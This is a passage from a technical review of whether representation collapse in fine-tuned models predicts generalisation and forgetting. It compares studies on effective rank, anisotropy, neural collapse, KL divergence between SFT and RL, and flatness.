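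Some changes may also be too small to distinguish from chance. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compared the effects of training with the differences between repeated runs. SFT produced a consistent change larger than these differences. The study did not detect one for GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, but cautions that this result does not measure how large the change was.

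### A chain of fine-tuning stages

Liu and colleagues make the most direct claim that post-training causes harmful collapse. They trained models in several stages and argue that each stage concentrates the features further and makes the next task harder to learn. Most runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a low-rank update, here of rank 16 or less, to each of the selected weight matrices.

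After every stage, they measured the features on the same fixed set of texts. They also fine-tuned the model from each stage on a new task with a fixed training budget, and the table lists the resulting score as the future score. Effective rank is given as a fraction of the number of features. Update overlap measures how far the LoRA updates of different stages share their main directions. The results are for one sequence of stages in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

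| Stage | Target score | Effective rank | Anisotropy | CKA with base | Update overlap | Future score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.2 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 | – | 71.0 |
| General SFT | 62.8 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics SFT | 67.5 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 66.8 |
| Code SFT | 66.9 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 64.9 |
| Safety SFT | 70.1 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 60.7 |
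| General refresh | – | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 65.2 |

Over the first five rows, effective rank correlates with the future score at 0.99. But the number of completed stages correlates with it at −0.99, so these rows cannot separate the effect of rank from that of more training. The last row is more informative because rank and the future score both recovered after a short return to general instructions, even though the model had trained for longer. However, anisotropy and update overlap also recovered, and each predicts the final score about as well as rank does.

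A second table in the paper compares four models after training on mathematics, code, safety and long written-out reasoning, using an index that averages five signs of collapse. In every model, training domains with a higher index always had lower future scores. This is consistent with the claim, but the index combines feature geometry with update overlap, so it does not isolate rank.

Liu and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism. If a new task depends on a direction along which the features have variance σ², and the noise stays the same, the number of examples needed to find that direction grows roughly in proportion to 1/σ². Halving the variance would therefore roughly double the data required. This mechanism would harm only tasks that use the weakened directions.

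The statistical evidence is thin. Liu and colleagues describe a regression that predicts the future score from several geometric measures, but they don't report its coefficients or any confidence intervals, even in the appendix. They used three random seeds for the main one-billion-parameter runs and report three-seed averages of future scores by domain, without a measure of spread. They state that the target score rises throughout the sequence, although it fell slightly after the code stage.

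The rank values are surprisingly high. A value of 0.74 implies that the variance is spread over the equivalent of about three quarters of the features. By the same formula, the figures in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* for a smaller Qwen model correspond to 0.001 in a middle layer and 0.19 in the last layer. The models and texts differ, but independent researchers would need to reproduce the high values before the paper reporting them could count as strong evidence.

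### Why the studies may disagree

The results conflict most clearly at the first stage, where general SFT raised the rank of Llama-3.1-8B but lowered that of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both studies centred the features and computed effective rank from eigenvalues, so the formula does not explain the difference, though several other choices might.

| Choice | *Tracing the Representation Geometry* | Liu and colleagues |
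|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B in the main sequence |
| Weights updated | All | Mostly LoRA |
| Tokens measured | Last token of each text | All tokens |
| Texts | 15,000 from the web | 12,000 prompts with responses, from six domains |
| Later stages | DPO, RLVR | Mathematics, code and safety SFT |

The choice of texts used for measurement may matter most. SFT teaches a model to answer in a few standard formats, such as a polite refusal or a numbered solution. This could make features measured on prompts and responses more alike, while features of ordinary web text stay as varied as before. Liu and colleagues found that safety training had its strongest effect on the later part of responses, which fits this explanation.

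Measuring all tokens instead of the last one could have a similar effect. Most tokens in a response are routine continuations of its format, so they would dominate an average over all positions. By contrast, the last token of a web text can fall anywhere in a sentence, so the model has to predict many different continuations. The first token's extremely large activations can also distort an all-token measurement.

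LoRA restricts each update to a few directions, which could concentrate variance in a way that full fine-tuning would not. Liu and colleagues included a full fine-tuning run to check this, but did not report its results separately in their tables. A simple way to resolve the conflict would be to apply both sets of measurements to the same checkpoints, with and without LoRA.

### Perfect ranking, broken text

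A model can lose the ability to write text while the usual geometric measures look normal. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank four possible responses to driving situations. Each response's score was its average log-probability per token, and the loss rewarded scoring better responses above worse ones. On 600 new lists of responses, the trained model put the best response first 99.5% of the time, but when asked to generate text, it repeated the meaningless token "textt" in almost every sample.

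When repeated on 17 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the same training caused 14 to collapse within six times the original training budget. Twelve repeated a single token, and the other two cycled through forms of the word "collision" or "crash". Of the three that did not collapse, two had trained for only three times the budget. Full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B produced the same failure, so LoRA was not the cause.

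Li and colleagues trace the failure to a shift that all the final features share. At each position t in a text, they split the change in the features into two parts:

h_t(after) − h_t(before) = b + r_t.

The offset b is the average change over positions and responses, and r_t is the change left at position t after subtracting b. In the six runs checked, the offsets of individual responses pointed in almost the same direction, with median cosine similarities above 0.97. The offsets for preferred and rejected responses were also closely aligned.

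A ranking loss hardly resists such a shift because it depends only on differences between scores. If the scores of both responses fall by the same amount, their difference stays the same. In four collapsing runs, the offset alone lowered the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the margin between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. (A fall of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7.)

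Because the head is linear, adding b to the features adds a fixed amount to each token's score. Suppose the original model scores its top choice 20 points above "textt". If the offset raises "textt" by 25 points relative to that choice, "textt" now scores higher. Li and colleagues call the relative increase divided by the original gap the dose, which here is 25/20, or 1.25. In 510 snapshots from ten collapsing models, no token took over most positions while the median dose was below 1. A dose above 1 was not always enough for a takeover, since Llama-3.2-3B reached 2.75 and still wrote nearly normal text.

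Interventions provide strong evidence that the offset causes the failure. Adding it to the features of a copy of the base model that had not been trained further made the same token dominate, while random shifts of the same length did not. In the collapsed model, subtracting half of the offset's effect from the token scores reduced the share of degenerate outputs on 60 prompts from 100% to 0%, so the features must still have contained much of the information needed to write normal text.

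The 14 failures came from a loss that keeps pushing the responses apart long after the model has ranked them correctly. Standard DPO stops much earlier, as the next table shows for Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The stopping margin is the gap between the responses, in nats per token, at which the loss almost stops pushing them apart.

| Loss | Budget | Stopping margin | Length of offset | Dose | Degenerate samples |
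|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 84 | 1.92 | 99% |
| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 114 | 0.29 | 0.7% |
| SimPO, all weights | 3× | 2.4 | 85 | 1.29 | 80% |
| DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 14 | 0.08 | 3% |
| DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 44 | 0.12 | 1% |

Whether the offset causes repetition depends on its direction as well as its length. SimPO at the normal budget had the longest offset in the table, but the offset did not make any one token likely enough to cause repetition. Its text still deteriorated into strings of unrelated words, and a separate model trained to judge responses preferred its samples to the base model's on only 7% of prompts. SFT on the driving data also produced a shared offset, of length 56, but no single token dominated the output.

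Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, those with higher accuracy on held-out rankings tended to generate text that the judge liked less (rank correlation −0.78). Ranking accuracy is an in-distribution measure of the task the model trained on, so it could not reveal the damage to generation.

Centred geometric measures, including effective rank and CKA, would also miss the offset, because a shared shift does not affect them. Uncentred measures, such as average cosine similarity, would change. If the original vectors were centred on the origin and about 100 long, an offset of length 92, as in the "textt" model, would raise their average cosine similarity from 0 to about 0.46. This would look like a collapse, even though a new head could compensate for the shift.

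In a real run, the remaining changes r_t could also affect the rank, which Li and colleagues did not measure. The result would also depend on the text used. The centred features might look healthy on a fixed set of normal texts but would probably look collapsed on the model's own output, because a sequence that repeats one token gives the model little variation to represent.

A more direct test is to compare the average features before and after training and compute which tokens the difference favours. In seven of nine models that Li and colleagues followed closely, the token that later took over was already among the eight most favoured up to 1,200 training steps before the collapse.

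## Does geometry predict generalisation better than simpler quantities do?

In the experiments that compare them directly, two simpler quantities usually predict generalisation better than geometry does. A language model's loss on familiar text predicts its loss on unfamiliar text better than effective rank does. The change in a model's output probabilities during fine-tuning predicts forgetting better than the distance its features have moved does. But pretraining loss is a poor guide to performance after fine-tuning, and a large change in output probabilities sometimes accompanies an improvement on other tasks.

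### A test on 108 models

Kulkarni and colleagues ran the most systematic test of effective rank. They trained their 108 OLMo-style models on the Pile, a large public text collection, with 18 versions at each of six sizes from 4 to 75 million parameters. The versions differed in the amount of training text (8 to 128 billion tokens), the batch size (the number of sequences per training step), the weight decay, the learning rate and how far the learning rate fell by the end of training.

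The study's main measure was the effective rank of the unembedding (output) matrix. Its secondary measure was the effective rank of the last-layer features at the last token of each text. The study correlated both with the models' losses. Lower loss is better, so a negative correlation means that models with higher rank tended to perform better.

The table shows rank correlations across the suite. The adjusted columns hold the training settings constant, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant adjusted correlation.

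| Loss | Output matrix, raw | Output matrix, adjusted | Features, raw | Features, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile text | −0.70 | −0.13 | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| Code, counted as out-of-distribution | −0.67 | −0.13 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Pile text, after quantisation | −0.69 | −0.21* | 0.73 | −0.07 |
| Mathematical text, after fine-tuning on it | −0.64 | −0.18 | 0.91 | −0.31* |
| Pile text, after the same fine-tuning | −0.63 | −0.18 | 0.88 | −0.05 |

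In the raw columns, higher rank correlates with better generalisation when measured on the output matrix, but with worse generalisation when measured on the features. Adjustment removes most of both correlations.

**In-distribution loss.** Models with a higher-rank output matrix tended to have a lower loss on Pile text, but there were many exceptions. Ranks ranged from 40% to 80% of the maximum among 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, and from 10% to 80% among the smallest models with a loss around 6.5. The worst models had been trained at high learning rates and were not the most collapsed. When the researchers predicted the loss of held-out models from size, computation and training tokens, adding the rank of the output matrix did not improve the predictions.

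Loss on code, which was out of distribution, rose almost linearly with loss on Pile text but had no consistent relation to rank. In-distribution loss was therefore a better predictor of out-of-distribution loss than rank was. All the models shared one design and one training dataset, which probably makes such a regular pattern more likely.

Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned every model on Python code and, separately, on mathematical web text. Neither the rank of the output matrix nor the pretraining loss reliably predicted the loss after fine-tuning. Feature rank did somewhat better. Adding it as a predictor alongside model size, compute and number of tokens raised the share of variance explained in held-out models by about 7 percentage points for Python and 3 for mathematics. The researchers do not consider this improvement consistent enough to be useful, but it is the strongest sign in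 their study that feature geometry adds information beyond these simpler quantities. They measured rank before fine-tuning, so the result does not show whether a fall in rank during fine-tuning is harmful.

After fine-tuning, the models had similar losses on Pile text whatever their starting rank. Higher-rank models appeared to forget slightly more, as measured by the rise in loss, but they had often started from a lower loss. A model whose loss rises from 5 to 7 has forgotten twice as much by this measure as one whose loss rises from 6 to 7, although both end up equally good. The models with low weight decay, which were the most collapsed, tended to perform best on Pile text even after fine-tuning.

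Developers often quantise a finished model, rounding its weights to fewer bits to save memory. Among the smallest models, those with lower rank nearly always had higher loss after quantisation. Some with extremely low rank had performed well before it but deteriorated badly afterwards. The largest models showed no consistent pattern. An appendix to the paper also contradicts the main text by describing the least affected models as having lower rank, so the finding is secure only for the most collapsed small models.

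### How training settings create the correlation

Rank can correlate with performance without affecting it if the same training settings influence both. Batch size is the clearest example. Small batches lowered the rank of the output matrix, probably because common tokens dominate each update and push many rows of the matrix in similar directions. Larger batches average over more tokens and kept the rank higher. Rank and performance improved together until the loss reached its minimum at an intermediate batch size, after which performance got worse while rank kept rising.

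Similarly, stronger weight decay raised the rank in models of every size. However, models with 4 and 8 million parameters performed best with weak weight decay, while larger ones benefited from somewhat stronger decay.

| Change in training | Rank of output matrix | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Improves, then worsens |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Worsens in the smallest models, can improve in larger ones |
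| Higher learning rate at the end of training | Rises | Worsens |
| More training tokens | Rises | Improves |

The correlation across all the models therefore depends on which settings the researchers varied. High rank would look beneficial in a suite that varied only the number of tokens, and harmful in one that varied only the final learning rate. Even the token result is ambiguous, because the researchers increased the batch size along with the number of tokens to keep the number of training steps equal.

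Using a single matrix both to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens also raised rank without consistently lowering loss. In the smallest model, sharing the matrix raised its rank from 48.7% to 56.2% and increased the loss from 6.68 to 6.78. In the largest, it raised the rank from 84.6% to 87.6% and reduced the loss from 4.62 to 4.59.

Rank could still affect performance despite the adjusted correlations. If larger batches improved performance by raising the rank, holding batch size constant would hide that effect. The adjustment shows only that rank adds little to predictions of performance once the training settings are known. To test for causation, researchers would have to change the rank directly and keep everything else the same, which Kulkarni and colleagues recommend but did not do.

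The relationship between rank and loss may also depend on model size. When the researchers analysed each size separately, the adjusted correlation was close to zero in the smallest models and −0.48 in the largest, the only size for which it was significant. This is weak evidence, since there were 18 models per size, and whether rank is more informative in models of practical size remains open. The study did not examine intermediate layers.

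### Low rank without degradation

Earlier researchers had blamed low rank for saturation, in which small language models get worse late in pretraining. Nearly all their evidence came from one model family, Pythia. In Pythia-14M (14 million parameters), the loss on familiar text rises near the end of training, just as the rank of the output matrix drops sharply.

Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with the same configuration, except that the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer ran one after the other instead of in parallel. Neither the late rise in loss nor the drop in rank appeared. They trained another OLMo-14M on only 8 billion tokens, with a batch size of 32. Its rank fell much lower, but its loss did not rise.

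Low rank is therefore not enough to cause saturation, at least over a training run of that length. The paper also concludes that low rank is not necessary for saturation, but this comparison doesn't show that, because the only model that got worse also lost rank. How fast the rank falls may matter more than how low it gets, since it dropped abruptly in Pythia-14M and gradually in the short OLMo run. Other differences could also explain the contrast, such as Pythia's output matrix stretching its inputs much more strongly in its dominant direction.

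### Is anisotropy harmful?

Researchers have argued about anisotropy for longer. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021) describes the older view that vectors confined to a narrow cone leave most of the space unused, which limits how well a model can distinguish between words. Support came from older systems that gave each word one fixed vector. Removing the strongest directions from these vectors improved their scores on word-similarity tests, as *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) recounts. Researchers then developed similar corrections for Transformers and reported small gains on some tasks.

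Ding and colleagues tested three of these corrections. One penalises high cosine similarity between the rows of the output matrix, another makes the matrix's singular values decline slowly, and the third maps the features to an evenly spread distribution. On the GLUE language tasks, only 2 of 100 comparisons showed a significant improvement over the uncorrected model, about as many as expected by chance.

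In translation, the method that controls singular values raised an isotropy score from 0.88 to 1.00, the maximum. Translation quality, measured by BLEU, fell from 26.2 to 22.9 for English to Romanian and from 22.8 to 16.3 for German to English. Higher isotropy may have caused these drops, but the method may also have disrupted training. On several GLUE tasks, models trained with it gave the same answer to every input. The other two methods hardly changed the isotropy score in translation, so we can't use their results to judge the effect of higher isotropy.

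Rudman and Eickhoff changed isotropy in both directions. They fine-tuned three encoders, BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, with the loss

L = L_task + λ(1 − I),

where I is an isotropy score computed from the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix. It is 1 when all the eigenvalues are equal and 0 when one direction holds all the variance. A positive λ pushes the features towards isotropy, and a negative λ pushes them away from it.

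Performance tended to fall as isotropy rose, most clearly in question answering, entailment and sentence similarity. Fine-tuning with a negative λ beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 combinations of encoder and task, and tied in one. The average gain was only about 0.35 points, and part of it may come from having more settings to tune. The trend across values of λ is stronger evidence than the individual gains.

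Rudman and Eickhoff found that penalising average cosine similarity mainly moved the centre of the features towards the origin. After fine-tuning on film-review sentiment with this penalty, all three encoders still had isotropy scores below 0.01 in the last layer. Older studies that used the penalty to promote isotropy may therefore have tested the effect of moving the centre rather than the effect of isotropy.

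Classification tends to make features anisotropic. Suppose two equally common classes have means at +m and −m along one direction, and the features have variance s² around each mean in every direction. The total variance is then m² + s² along the line between the classes and s² in any perpendicular direction. With m = 3 and s = 1, the ratio is 10 to 1, and it grows as the classes move further apart. Rudman and Eickhoff cite a mathematical argument that isotropy and clustering are incompatible aims. Kulkarni and colleagues cite two studies in which anisotropy did not harm clustering.

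However, Rudman and Eickhoff tested each encoder only on the task used for fine-tuning, so their results do not show how anisotropy affects transfer to other tasks. They also note that encouraging isotropy throughout pretraining might have a different effect from imposing it during a short fine-tuning run.

### How far the outputs have moved

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, predict forgetting from a model's outputs instead of its features. For each prompt x from the new task, they compare the probabilities that the base model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π give to every possible answer y:

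KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) ln[ π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ].

They then average this KL divergence over the prompts. The calculation needs no examples of earlier tasks, so it is practical for a model with too many abilities to list.

Two models can be equally accurate on the new task and still differ greatly in KL divergence. Suppose a network sees a handwritten digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity, so all five even labels are correct for an even digit. For one image of an even digit, the base model gives each even label a probability of 18% and each odd label 2%. The table shows two fine-tuned models that each give the even labels a total probability of 99%.

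| Model | Label "0" | Each other even label | Each odd label | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 18% | 18% | 2% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, evenly spread | 19.8% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned, prefers "0" | 95% | 1% | 0.2% | 2.01 |

Shenfeld and colleagues used this task for their most controlled experiment. They trained a small network on digits and on pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it only on digits, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. They did this with several training methods and about 500 runs of each. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting a quadratic curve explained for each predictor.

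| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL from base to fine-tuned model | 0.96 |
| KL in the opposite order | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in features, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

KL divergence was clearly a better predictor of forgetting than the distance the features had moved, but that distance is a crude geometric measure. The experiment did not include effective rank, anisotropy or neural collapse, so it does not show that KL divergence would beat every geometric measure. In language models, KL divergence explained less of the variation in forgetting, with an R² of 0.71.

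### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The language-model experiments compared SFT with reinforcement learning (RL). Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. RL rewarded only success, with no penalty for moving away from the base model. They trained dozens of versions and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and earlier abilities. They tested the language model's earlier abilities on six unrelated benchmarks.

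As models improved on the new task, their performance on earlier tasks stayed nearly constant with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics. SFT on the chemistry questions caused substantial forgetting in Qwen models at all three sizes tested (3, 7 and 14 billion parameters).

The explanation is that RL trains on answers sampled from the model itself. Let S be the set of correct answers to a prompt, and let q be any distribution that gives only correct answers. Then

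KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π₀(·|S)) − ln π₀(S),

where π₀(·|S) is the base model's distribution after removing the wrong answers and rescaling the rest. The last term does not depend on q, so the closest fully correct distribution to the base model is π₀(·|S). RL moves towards it by making the model's own correct answers more likely. SFT moves towards whatever answers the teacher supplied, which may be correct but unlikely under the base model.

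Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL converges to the closest correct solution, but the proof assumes conditions that neural networks do not generally satisfy. It also uses KL divergence in the opposite order from their best predictor. The order makes no difference in the digit example, because spreading the probability evenly over the even labels minimises the divergence either way.

Further experiments support the explanation:

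- In the digit task, SFT on labels chosen to minimise KL divergence caused less forgetting than RL.
- Also in the digit task, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched that model's trade-off.
- In the chemistry task, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like full RL, while a method that contrasted correct and incorrect answers from other sources behaved like SFT.

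Together, these results suggest that the choice of answers matters more than the training algorithm.

RL also preserved the geometry of the features better. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the RL model's features had a similarity of 0.94 to the base model's, compared with 0.56 for an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task. Similarity was measured with a version of CKA restricted to each text's nearest neighbours. This comparison cannot show whether changed features caused the forgetting, because the SFT model had also moved further from the base model in KL divergence. The researchers also did not train new heads to check whether the SFT model's features had lost information.

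### Forgetting with unchanged features

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a theoretical example to show that SFT can cause forgetting even when the features do not change. The example is a linear head on fixed features, where each answer has several equally correct wordings. RL rewards any correct wording, while SFT also teaches the head to prefer the teacher's wording.

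Suppose the correct answer to a question from an earlier task is "yes", and the head scores each wording of "yes" at 2 and each wording of "no" at 1. If SFT on another task adds 1.5 to the score of one wording of "no", that wording scores 2.5 and the head gives the wrong answer.

Liang and colleagues prove that SFT can cause such errors even when every training answer is correct, whereas RL retains perfect accuracy. Their proof assumes that the head starts with no preference between wordings and that the teacher's preference between them is stronger for one answer than for the other. Because the features stay fixed, this kind of forgetting is not representation collapse.

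Limiting the change in outputs can also reduce the harm SFT does to performance on other tasks. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first trains an ordinary SFT model. It then trains the base model in steps, each towards a mixture of the model's current output probabilities and those of the SFT model. Performance on other benchmarks fell by more than 53% after ordinary SFT on mathematics or medical calculations, but by less than 5% with the gradual method, which kept most of the gain on the new task.

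This result supports the idea that smaller changes in outputs cause less forgetting, but it may not fit the KL rule exactly. If every step succeeded perfectly, the model would eventually match the SFT model's output probabilities on the new task, and therefore its KL divergence from the base model. The rule can explain the benefit if training stops well before that point. Otherwise, forgetting must also depend on the path taken during training.

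### An SFT model that beat the RL models

SFT does not always generalise worse than RL. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics. They used 48,000 problems for RL and 40,000 worked solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, for SFT. They also trained a second RL version of the Qwen model with 5,000 coding problems added. The Qwen SFT model scored higher than both RL versions on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

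| Model and test | Base | SFT | RL, mathematics | RL, mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 46.2 |
| Qwen, non-mathematics benchmarks below base | – | 10 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 5 of 14, one tied |
| Gemma, GPQA-Diamond | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 | – |
| Gemma, AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 | – |
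| Gemma, non-mathematics benchmarks below base | – | 14 of 14 | 10 of 14 | – |

The same Qwen SFT model did worse than its base on most other benchmarks, so its GPQA-Diamond result is an exception to a broader pattern of forgetting. It had also learned much more mathematics than the RL models, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods that performed similarly on the new task. Part of its advantage on science questions may come from reasoning skills it learned from the larger model.

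Some of the apparent forgetting may be a failure to follow the answer format. Both SFT models scored exactly 0 on HaluEval, which requires the answer "Yes" or "No". A model that had lost all the relevant knowledge but still answered "Yes" or "No" would get some questions right by chance, so these models were probably not answering in the required form.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference between Qwen and Gemma partly to the teacher. Solutions from a Qwen model are closer to what another Qwen model would write, so training on them should change it less. This agrees with the KL explanation, but they do not report KL divergence for these models. Measuring it on the mathematics prompts would show whether the Gemma SFT model, which got worse on all 14 other benchmarks, had moved further from its base model than the Qwen SFT model had.

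## Does preventing collapse improve generalisation?

Experiments so far give little evidence that preventing collapse itself improves generalisation. In the most direct test, suppressing neural collapse left accuracy on new images of the training classes unchanged. Penalties that keep a model close to its pretrained state do protect its performance on other tasks, often with little loss of performance on the fine-tuning task. But these penalties restrict many changes besides collapse, and simply limiting how far the weights move gives much of the same benefit.

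### What a clean test needs

In an intervention, researchers change the amount of collapse and check whether generalisation changes with it. A correlation is weaker evidence because the models being compared usually differ in other ways. For example, *When Adaptation Hurts* (2026) fine-tunes MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, and compares its feature drift, measured with CKA, with its out-of-distribution failures. Even if the two were closely correlated, something else, such as a high learning rate, could have caused both.

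Functional collapse is by definition a loss of usefulness for other tasks, so the open question is whether preventing geometric collapse prevents that loss.

To test this on the sentiment encoder, researchers could fine-tune one copy normally and a second copy with a penalty that stops its effective rank from falling. Both copies would need the same amount of training and would have to reach the same accuracy on film reviews, since a penalty strong enough to stop all learning would also preserve every pretrained feature. The researchers would then train new heads on each copy for topic, entailment and grammar, tasks they had not used to choose the strength of the penalty.

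A third copy would serve as a control. Its penalty would limit the change in weights or outputs as much as the second copy's penalty does, but would not stop the rank from falling. If the second and third copies transferred equally well, the benefit would come from limiting change in general, not from preventing collapse.

### Suppressing neural collapse

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) first studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on new ones. This delay makes it easier to distinguish changes that accompany memorisation from those that accompany generalisation. They trained a two-layer transformer for a million steps on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder. Their measure of collapse, the sum of CDNV over all pairs of classes, began to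 fall while the network was still only memorising.

Collapse could still have been a cause, since causes come before their effects. Han and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 with the loss

L = L_task − λC,

where C is the collapse measure. A higher C means less collapse, so this loss rewards the network for spreading out each class. After a brief drop, C rose throughout training, and the angles between the class means moved far from the simplex arrangement. Accuracy on new images stayed at about 78%, the same as with ordinary training. Preventing neural collapse therefore neither helped nor harmed in-distribution generalisation.

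Han and colleagues also state that networks encouraged to collapse generalise equally well, but the experiments they describe only suppress collapse. The collapsed networks in the comparison collapsed on their own during ordinary training.

The result depended on the settings. Of the five values of λ they tried, only 0.001 worked as intended. A larger value made training unstable, and smaller ones had almost no effect. When they added random crops and flips and adapted the network to small images, accuracy rose to 94%, but the penalty no longer increased C. The evidence therefore comes from a fairly weak classifier.

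C could also have risen without reducing the kind of collapse that matters for the task, if much of the added variation lies in directions that the head ignores. Directional CDNV would then have stayed low, but Han and colleagues did not measure it.

### Flatness as an alternative explanation

Han and colleagues argue that generalisation depends on flatness instead. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. They use relative flatness, which multiplies the curvature of the loss by the size of the weights, so that merely rescaling units in the network does not change it. They apply it only to the head. For one training example, the version they compute is

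R = ‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − Σ p_c²),

where W is the head's weight matrix, h is the feature vector and p_c is the predicted probability of class c. Despite the name, a lower value means a flatter solution. The last factor measures uncertainty. With two classes, it is 0.5 if both have a probability of 50%, but only about 0.02 if one has 99%. In the grokking experiment, R stayed high during memorisation and dropped sharply around the time generalisation began.

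Their theorem explains why collapse and flatness often appear together. Suppose K classes have fully collapsed, each class mean is a distance M from the centre, and each head vector equals the matching centred mean multiplied by s. If the centre itself is not too far from the origin, then

R ≤ s²K³M⁴ exp(−sM²K/(K − 1)).

With ten classes and M = 1, the bound is about 97 for s = 5, 1.5 for s = 10 and 0.00009 for s = 20. The features are equally collapsed in all three cases, and only the size of the head's weights differs. Training encourages larger weights because they produce larger scores, which make correct predictions more confident. Collapse can therefore lead to a flat solution, but a network can also reach one without collapsing.

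The researchers tested whether flatness matters by training networks with the loss L_task − λR, which rewards sharp solutions. The table shows approximate accuracy on held-out data. SST-5 is a set of film-review sentences labelled with five grades of sentiment. The two language models were pretrained, while the image networks started from random weights.

| Model | Dataset | Ordinary training | Kept from flat solutions |
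|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% |
| ViT-Tiny | ImageNet-100 | 43% | 38% |
| TinyBERT | SST-5 | 44% | 38% |
| DistilGPT2 | SST-5 | 45% | 37% |

All four models still labelled nearly every training example correctly. When the researchers removed the penalty partway through training, accuracy recovered to about the ordinary level, a delayed improvement like grokking. In the ResNet-18, R fell from about 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end.

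This is good evidence that the penalty harms generalisation, but weaker evidence that flatness is necessary. When Han and colleagues removed the penalty, they also raised the learning rate, began to lower it gradually and added weight decay, which may have contributed to the recovery. The penalty also rewards uncertain predictions and large weights, either of which could reduce accuracy by itself. In one variation, R remained high under a tighter limit on the size of the head's weights, but the ResNet-18 reached about 75% accuracy. A weaker penalty also kept R high, with accuracy only slightly below 78%.

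None of these experiments measured transfer. Fine-tuning TinyBERT on film reviews closely resembles the sentiment-encoder example, but in that experiment the researchers manipulated flatness rather than collapse, and they trained no new heads for other tasks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also could not have shown whether the representations had lost differences between images of the same class.

### Preserving similarity to the pretrained features

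Other methods try to preserve the pretrained features or the weights that produce them. *Keeping Representation Similarity in Finetuning for Medical Image Analysis* (Zu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepSim, which aims to keep the CKA between the fine-tuned and pretrained features above a chosen threshold. The current version of the paper, *Exploring Representation Invariance in Finetuning* (2025), calls the method RIFT.

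Calculating CKA at every training step is slow, so RIFT uses a substitute:

L = L_task + ‖Σ₁ − QᵀΣ₀Q‖².

Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the pretrained and current features in the last layer before the head. Q is a rotation that the method learns during training, which lets the features rotate without a penalty.

For the best possible Q, this substitute penalty equals the sum of the squared differences between the two ordered lists of eigenvalues, so it is zero whenever the spectra match, whatever the features encode. CKA also depends on which image has which features. Shuffling the feature vectors among the images would leave the covariance unchanged, so the penalty could be zero, but CKA would drop to nearly zero. RIFT is therefore close to a direct intervention on geometric collapse, since features with the same spectrum have the same effective rank.

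The researchers fine-tuned a vision transformer on five medical datasets, including skin lesions, eye scans and chest X-rays. The table shows the average results. The direct penalty adds 1 − CKA to the loss and gives it a fifth of the total weight.

| Method | Average accuracy score | CKA with pretrained features |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 72.02 | 0.52 |
| RIFT | 71.03 | 0.68 |
| Direct CKA penalty | 68.79 | 0.76 |
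| Training the head only | 61.41 | 1.00, since the features do not change |

RIFT kept the features more similar but scored about one point lower. Zu and colleagues did not train new heads for other tasks, so the experiment does not show whether the preserved features transferred better. They judged generalisation by sharpness, here the largest rise in loss that a small change to the weights could cause. Average sharpness fell by 42%, from 0.0271 to 0.0158, but more than four fifths of this drop came from one dataset, the eye scans. Flatness tracked accuracy only loosely in some of Han and colleagues' runs, so sharpness cannot replace a test on other tasks.

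Features can become less similar to the pretrained ones without hurting performance on the new task. *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation* (2025) fine-tuned vision transformers on five medical datasets. Full fine-tuning beat both linear probing and training from scratch, even though the features became less similar.

### Preserving neighbours

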